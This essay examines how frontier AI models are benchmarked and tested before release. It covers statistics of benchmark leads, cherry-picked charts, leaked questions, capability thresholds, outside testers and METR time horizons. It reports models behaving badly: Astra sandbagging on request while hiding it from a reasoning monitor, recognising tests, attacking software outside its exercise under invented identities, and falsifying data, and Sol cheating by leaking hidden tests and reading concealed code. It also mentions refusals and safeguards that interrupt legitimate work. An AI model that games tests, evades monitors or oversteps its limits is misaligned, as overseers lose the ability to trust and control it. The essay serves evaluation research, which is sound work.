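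Goemans and colleagues also consider an objection similar to Greenblatt's view. If the model still limits what a better harness or more computation can achieve, testing the model should catch most of what matters. Big Sleep and other well-known examples did use models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if the best possible performance stays the same, more people become able to reach a dangerous level. This is a good answer for misuse, where the number of capable attackers matters, but it doesn't show that release tests badly underestimate the best models.

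They suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the model's absolute limit. New techniques would change that estimate, so they also want developers to retest models after release. Gains from using more computation per answer are the easiest to forecast because they are starting to follow measurable trends, while gains from a clever new harness are much harder to anticipate.

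### How solid is a 5.5-point lead?

Many launch claims concern much smaller differences than those on ARC-AGI-3, so chance and the details of the comparison matter more. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduced this benchmark, which more than 250 industry experts helped develop. Its tasks are long professional assignments, such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual report into structured data, and a program can check the results.

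According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, version 1.1 of the benchmark has 122 public tasks and gives each model two results. The pass rate counts only fully completed tasks, while the score includes partial credit. GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%. IBTimes UK reported that the 5.5-point lead is in the score that includes partial credit.

Astra ran at xhigh effort and Fable at maximum, which probably helped Fable's score, though more effort doesn't always help. The maximum setting also made Fable more expensive, and OpenAI said Astra had won at 5% of Fable's cost. If Fable had run at a lower setting, Astra might have shown a larger lead in score but a smaller saving.

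The models on the leaderboard also run in different harnesses. The harness made little difference for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which scored 58.9% in Codex and 57.9% in Claude Code. But on MBABench 2.0, a separate test of financial modelling in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

Fable's score also leaves out nine of the tasks. If OpenAI measured the new Astra's 5.2-point gain from GPT-6 Astra's leaderboard score of 73.1%, the new Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable about 72.8%. Fable's score would rise to 74.8% with full marks on all nine missing tasks and fall to 67.4% with zero on all of them. The new Astra would therefore lead by between 3.5 and 10.9 points, so the missing tasks alone couldn't put Fable ahead.

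Chance is a bigger problem. The 122 tasks are a sample of the professional work that people care about, and another sample would have produced somewhat different scores. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. With a pass rate of 50% and 122 tasks, it is 4.5 points. If two models were tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 6.4 points. A 5.5-point lead would then be less than one standard error, and researchers usually look for about two.

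The top of the leaderboard is even closer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 56 tasks passed (45.9%), and the model in fifth place passed 51.

Partial credit reduces the error, because scores that can fall anywhere from 0% to 100% vary less than scores that must be one or the other. GPT-6 Astra passed 52 tasks and averaged 53% on the other 70. If every incomplete task had earned exactly 53%, the standard error of its overall score would be 2.1 points. If some had earned almost nothing and others almost full marks, it could be as high as 4.0 points. If the two newer models have similar spreads, the standard error of the difference would be between 3.0 and 5.7 points.

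Giving both models the same tasks reduces the error further, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores. For two models with equal standard errors,

standard error of the difference = standard error of one model × √(2(1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. When r is 0.5, the pass-or-fail error falls from 6.4 points to 4.5, and the partial-credit error falls to between 2.1 and 4.0.

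Astra's lead is therefore between one and two and a half standard errors. Astra is probably better at tasks like these, but the evidence is not strong. Someone with both models' results on each task could calculate the actual standard error in a few minutes.

### The best of several runs

Chance raises scores about as often as it lowers them, but a developer who publishes only the best of several runs will usually overstate what the model can do. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 122 tasks on every run. Its scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. On average, the best of five runs will be 5.3 points above the model's true pass rate, and the best of ten will be 7 points above it.

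Real models pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time, so the effect is usually smaller. If the outcome were uncertain on only half of the tasks, the best of five runs would still be 3.7 points too high on average, which is enough to look like a real lead over a rival tested only once.

The same thing happens when a developer tries several harnesses or effort settings and reports the best result. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was the highest of six results that averaged 98.3%, though this made little difference so close to the top of the scale. It also happens unintentionally on leaderboards. When several models are about equally good, the one in first place has usually had some luck and will tend to score a little lower if retested.

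To avoid this, a developer can use one set of runs to find the best harness or setting, then discard those scores and report the average of new runs. The new scores will be just as noisy, but they won't be too high on average.

A single run can also understate what people could get from the available models. If two models each solve 60% of a set of problems, but not all the same ones, together they might solve 80%. Someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by running a program to see if it works, can try both models several times and keep an answer that works. An estimate of the best achievable performance has to count these gains without counting lucky guesses as ability. In practice, people often can't recognise the best answer, so their results will fall short of this estimate.

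How developers count repeated attempts can greatly change a result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. It could have answered each of the remaining questions correctly up to four times, so its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of questions it got right at least once could be as high as 100%. Comparing this strict measure with a rival's ordinary single-attempt score would unfairly favour the rival.

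### Selective charts and leaked questions

A developer can create the same kind of error by choosing which benchmarks to put in a launch chart. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor on 30 benchmarks, but chance makes the measured differences vary by about 5 points. The new model will score higher on about 15 of them, by an average of 4 points. A chart of only those 15 would report every score accurately and still show an improvement on every benchmark.

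Real charts usually mix genuine gains with this kind of selection. At the September launch, OpenAI led with GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The Italian site noze.it pointed out that OpenAI's tables also placed Astra fourth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. OpenAI disclosed these weaker results, but few people who read only the announcement would have known about them.

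Leaked answers can inflate a model's benchmark score. The model may have seen them in its training data, or it may find them during the test if it can search the web. Search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that this may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter their searches. The leaderboard marks the agents whose developers mention some kind of filtering.

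According to noze.it, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for finding ways to exploit software flaws, but 39% when the benchmark excluded historical vulnerabilities. If these figures are accurate, Astra may have relied partly on published accounts of the older vulnerabilities. But the newer ones may also have been harder, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

Benchmark designers try to prevent leaks by keeping questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports record scores only on tasks it hasn't published. Agents' Last Exam has private tasks too, and its maintainers plan to replace some of the public ones about every six months.

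Changing a benchmark's questions makes its scores harder to compare over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on the 147 public tasks in the archived version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and 73.1% on the 122 in version 1.1. If leaked answers had been the main influence on its score, new tasks should have lowered it, so version 1.1 is probably easier or graded more leniently. Claude Opus 5.5 led Astra by almost four points on the archived version but trailed it by 1.5 on version 1.1.

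## How is a system tested before its strengths and failures are known?

A developer must decide whether to release a model while its scores are still uncertain. Testing usually begins with the tasks the developer used to test the previous model. It then moves on to tests for dangerous abilities, probing by experts, simulated audits and re-creations of past failures. These stages overlap, and developers often repeat them on new checkpoints.

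### The same tasks for the old model and the new

Running a new model and its predecessor on the same tasks under the same conditions shows whether the new one is worse at any of them. The old model's score is also a useful reference point when the test is imperfect. Even side-by-side tables don't always compare models under the same conditions. For the FrontierCode benchmark in its September launch table, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions about writing clean code, and the footnote lists none for the other models.

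OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a much larger comparison. OpenAI collected 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produce the next turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated the models' behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

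Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a judge tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time.

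But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and other tests in the same system card showed that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than Sol's. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's bad behaviour, which would explain part of the drop. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The drop remained when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned this.

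Testing models under equal conditions can also hide how much they can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its standard hacking tests so that it can compare models from different years. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit understates what recent models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

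When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it tested the model's capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. But it ran ordinary safety tests at the lowest effort available to users, because most people use the model at that setting.

### Testing against a threshold

A new model may be too dangerous to release even if it is no more dangerous than the old one, so developers define levels of capability in advance and attach safeguards to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

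In biology, a "High" model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI checks for this mainly with written questions about laboratory work and compares the model with human experts. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold based on experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
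|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's result on practical know-how depends on how refusals are counted. Its scores on that 60-question test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, which puts it well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count as right. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. By that method, Astra would have 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on its most cautious assumption, that every refusal counts as a correct answer.

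OpenAI rated Astra "High" as a precaution because it passed three of the four thresholds. The written tests don't show that a novice with Astra's help could succeed in a laboratory, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

### "Rule in", "rule out" and "cannot rule out"

A tester can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by seeing the model use it. To rule the ability out, the tester usually has to show that the model fails at something much easier, even with good tools and plenty of attempts. Many models pass the easier tests but have not been seen doing the dangerous task. The developer then says that it "cannot rule out" the ability.

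OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability went through this middle stage. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" but not "Critical".

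On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it said that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

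The benchmarks alone would have been a weak basis for that rating. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, came partly from memory. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 flaws, disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, its score fell to 39%, but Sol managed only 5.5%. (The newer score seems to count only complete takeovers of the program, while the original benchmark gives credit for partial progress over five attempts, so the fall probably exaggerates the effect of memory.)

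Experts got more direct evidence by running Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. In one attack, just opening a file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer. A single success shows that Astra has the ability, whatever its benchmark scores are. A failure would have shown much less, because other experts might have succeeded with a better approach or more time. This kind of testing also doesn't give a reliable success rate, because the experts choose their targets and change their methods as they learn.

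The rating still required judgement, because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". But OpenAI didn't need to settle that before acting. Waiting for proof would have kept Astra in development under weaker controls for another 25 days, while acting unnecessarily would have delayed some research.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company warned that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

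Evaluators can rule out an ability using indirect evidence. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, although the model had cheated so often that METR had no reliable time horizon for it. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. In an earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had extended the trend aggressively over six months and still found low risk, but warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. This is a weakness because pre-release tests most need to catch unusually large jumps.

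### When a test score limits the risk

OpenAI describes its capability results in two apparently opposite ways. In the August update to GPT-5.6, it said that testing at maximum effort gives an "upper bound" on capability. In Astra's system card, it called the results a "lower bound", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might improve performance. The second description is safer because passing a test shows that a model can do at least that much. Ruling out better performance after release requires a further argument.

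Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a tester can estimate the most harm a model could do in actual use. The tester chooses a measure of harm, builds a task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best possible performance from the model on that task, and bases the estimate on the result. The estimate is an upper limit only if the tester gets at least as much out of the model as anyone or anything will after release.

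How well a test predicts misuse by people depends mostly on how the testers' effort and skill compare with the attackers'. If 100 full-time security contractors can't get a model to carry out an attack, a lone attacker, who is outnumbered and probably less skilled, is unlikely to succeed either. The same test would be much less reassuring about a state intelligence agency.

The limit also stops being valid when someone finds a better way to use the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test and restrict access if the result is worse, but no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

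Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem. Further training on the dangerous task can remove this behaviour, but only if the model also sandbags during that training. Redwood gives the example of a developer who trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on one of the tested tasks, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, the training never corrects it. Training can also fail when human graders can't tell the model's best work from slightly worse work.

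Redwood thought the models of the time probably couldn't underperform selectively in this way, but that is less reassuring for Astra. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide this, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

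Given these results, a developer can no longer argue that it would notice if Astra underperformed. It has to rely on other evidence, such as whether Astra's scores fit the trend from earlier models and whether Astra does better on easy problems than on hard ones. The results don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

### What can ten attempts establish?

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a tester can learn from a few long runs. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

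In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

It looks as though the newer checkpoint was twice as good, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a success rate is

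interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Any success rate between about 31% and 60% is therefore compatible with both results.

Because the intervals overlap, it helps to compare the checkpoints directly. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, split six to three. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

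The newer checkpoint also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never finished it, so this is further evidence that the newer one was stronger. AISI's observation that its estimate of the frontier can change with a later version of the same model is therefore reasonable, but the change from three successes to six would not establish it alone.

Ten attempts were enough to show that the April checkpoint could take over this network. For someone worried about attacks, the exact success rate also matters less than it might seem, because an attacker can try again. At 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

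By the same formula, a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. Ruling out an ability therefore takes many more runs than the few that can be enough to show it.

More attempts on the same network also wouldn't show how Mythos would perform on other networks. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected better results with more than 100 million tokens, so the test didn't measure the model's limit even on this network.

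### Audits by other AI models

Building a realistic network takes a lot of work. An automated audit is quicker because testers can use one AI model to question another or simulate its situation, including the replies of users and tools. They can then run hundreds of variations and look for behaviour that might be too rare to show up in ten.

AISI used this method to test whether Astra would attack outsiders during a difficult hacking exercise. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and Astra appeared to have internet access, perhaps by accident. Other language models simulated all the tool responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

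In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked open-source software that was not part of the exercise. In some runs it first invented identities or made useful contributions to gain the developers' trust. When AISI forbade internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether a target was allowed and sometimes attacked it anyway.

The main doubt is whether Astra would also attack outside a simulation. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking similar actions, so a model's belief that it is in a test is weak evidence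 that it wouldn't attack a real system.

Low rates of bad behaviour are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, put Astra in six test environments. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's aims in either direction.

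### Tests built from past failures

After a model causes an incident, a developer can re-create the situation to see whether the next model behaves differently. OpenAI did this after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test in July. It took the hardest problems from that test and placed a second, easier target in the surrounding software. The model was supposed to leave that target alone, even after failing repeatedly at its assigned problem.

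According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 48% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts Sol's rate at 56%, and the system card puts it at 55.4% at maximum effort. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, which is small compared with the gap between Sol and Astra. Astra also solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so it was still trying to do the work.

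A developer could get a zero by training the model on the test, but the model might then have learned only to avoid that particular trap. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that Astra learned something more general.

If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, for example, a 1% rate would still be possible, so a clean result isn't evidence that Astra never goes out of bounds. The calculation also applies only to the situation tested, which for Astra involved two planted services.

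AISI's simulated audit also drew on real incidents, and Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs, compared with "0% of cases" in OpenAI's launch announcement. AISI offered different targets and apparently open internet access, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that whether Astra stays in bounds depends on the situation and on how clearly the limits are stated, which the 0% figure alone barely reflects.

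### Who tests, and what they can see

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The access varies a good deal.

| Tester | Model | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint, a version without the usual refusals, full written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the published post |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Near-final checkpoint | Three days in total, with visible reasoning for two |
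| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release checkpoints, including one without the usual biology refusals | The main knowledge scores came from the version that refuses |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release model | Not enough time to finish testing how well monitors catch it when it acts as an agent |

METR's position shows how an evaluator's access can conflict with its independence. OpenAI gave METR access to the models, along with a guide to its harness and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot risk report. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the result. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers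 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Some of that information, such as how the developer trained the model, is hard to replace. A tester can observe the model's behaviour but not its training, and needs to know about the training to interpret the behaviour. For example, if the developer penalised the model for writing about cheating, reasoning that never mentions cheating is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

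For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the evaluation's assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities, the pressures on it during training, and how best to run it.

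The checklist makes OpenAI responsible for specific claims, which is better than leaving the assumptions unstated, but it doesn't allow METR to check those claims. Readers know even less than METR does, because METR removed some of the checklist's details and wording from its published report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said the omissions didn't affect the conclusions.

Governments can bring expertise and classified information that private testers lack, but most government testing is also voluntary. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. AI CERTS's *Google Grants CAISI Early Access, Advancing AI Safety Testing* reported that Google had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI access, and that there had been more than 40 assessments in total. It also raised questions about how much CAISI would publish, and when.

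Outsiders have still reported bad results under these arrangements. OpenAI's own system card includes AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets and Apollo's warning about its low rates. METR reported in an approved post that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. This is good evidence that testers can publish unfavourable results, but not that they always can, since the public wouldn't see a conclusion that a developer had blocked.

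Short access is probably the more common problem. Outsiders can find failures that the developer missed even in three days, but finding none in that time shows very little. METR adds that some questions can't be settled with any test of this kind. If later models appear to misbehave less, checking whether they have just learned to avoid the monitors would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

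### Releasing a model in stages

Even a large test can miss a rare failure. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, that failure probably would not have appeared in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks. If 650 organisations each ran 1,000 tasks, it would happen about six or seven times. A limited release therefore gives a developer a chance to find rarer problems while it can still restrict access.

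In October 2026, Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to some "cyber defenders", people who protect computer systems, through its Fairwind programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It planned to add other trusted partners gradually and to revise the model's safeguards before releasing it to developers. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing.

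Fairwind had more than 650 partners when it offered an earlier model, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google checks applicants' backgrounds, allows only their internal security teams to use its cyber models, and requires them to track that use. Partners may not share or resell access.

Defenders can try the model on real networks, with the alarms and security staff that AISI's simulation lacked. They can also patch their systems before attackers get a similar tool. But the rules that make the early stage safer also limit what Google can learn from it. Vetted security teams are unlikely to behave like criminals, so a few weeks without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards stop misuse. These teams also aren't typical customers, and they may not notice or report every failure.

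A limited release can also show whether safeguards get in the way of normal work. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it designed the GPT-5.6 preview partly to find out whether legitimate users could still work reliably and efficiently. OpenAI described its approach as starting conservatively and improving the safeguards based on real-world use.

Each improvement also changes the product that early users tested. If Google loosens Carbon's safeguards because they block too much legitimate security work, it can't rely on the defenders' earlier experience to judge how much misuse the new version allows. Google would have to repeat at least its misuse tests before opening the model to more people.

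## What happens when a new system outruns or games the tests?

Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do, and developers learn little from repeating the test. Benchmark designers call such a test saturated. Scores also become unreliable when a model passes by exploiting a bug or changes its behaviour because it recognises the test.

### When the tasks run out

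METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if some of its tasks are long enough for the model to fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee thought such a wide interval made it impossible to say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

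Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings, which would take about eleven months if horizons double every four months.

A model with a true success rate of only 55% on the longest tasks would still pass all five of them about one time in 20. Passing all five is therefore compatible with a 50% horizon barely above 16 hours, though it fits better with one of several hundred hours.

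Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one, because the outcome depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on all six attempts and failed about a third on all six. METR also runs the five longest tasks six times each, but those 30 attempts are closer to five pieces of evidence than to 30.

Saturation causes the most trouble when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automating research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Their answers are relevant evidence, but outsiders can't repeat the survey, and the respondents worked for the company releasing the model.

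### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

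The trend has continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures roughly match the earlier ones. Seven months of growth at that rate would take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 46 hours by Astra's release in September, close to a working week of about 40 hours. This is only a rough check, because the old and new estimates come from different tasks and "about a week" could cover a wide range.

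The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

It would help to know how many evaluations designed by people would have met the same standard. METR's staff are experts in this work and may reject most human proposals too. Accepting none of the models' evaluations would point to a striking failure if the staff would have accepted half of those designed by people, but it would be much weaker evidence of a gap between models and people if they would have accepted one in 20.

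The new tasks partly address an old criticism of METR's suite. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued that the suite provided almost no evidence about whether AI would replace human workers, because its tasks were so artificial. METR itself had acknowledged that automatic scoring left little room for value judgements, and that few tasks penalised mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut problems because their tasks are chosen so that a program can mark them.

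Open-ended tasks take more work to use, though. An automatic marking program, once written, can mark every later model's answers with little extra effort. If people have to judge the answers, the tester needs their time again for each new model and has to make sure their standards haven't changed since the last one.

### How much depends on the human times

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so errors in the human times carry over to the horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, because its contractors start without those professionals' background knowledge.

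*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

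The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

A bias that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people who attempted the longest tasks worked twice as fast as the rest, a task rated at 32 hours would take an ordinary contractor 64 hours. METR's measurements would then underestimate the best models' horizons and the rate of progress.

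METR's method also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

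According to Lee, METR's horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, then to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of the first increase falls in the stretch that Fithian found to be nearly flat, so it probably required less improvement than a tenfold rise suggests. The second increase was larger, took less time and lay on the steeper part. If Fithian is right, progress measured by difficulty accelerated more sharply than METR's chart shows.

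### What counts as success when a model cheats?

By June 2026, METR had run into a more basic problem. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often reached the required result by breaking the rules. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained details of the expected answer.

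METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate tries to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How well the model does when only honest work counts |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well it would do if it didn't cheat |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | How well it can pass the test by any means |

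Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a given length, honestly passing three, honestly failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When this happens on the longest tasks in the suite, the choice greatly changes the horizon, because at 30% the curve has fallen below one half within the range of tested lengths, while at 70% it reaches one half beyond the longest task, where there are no results.

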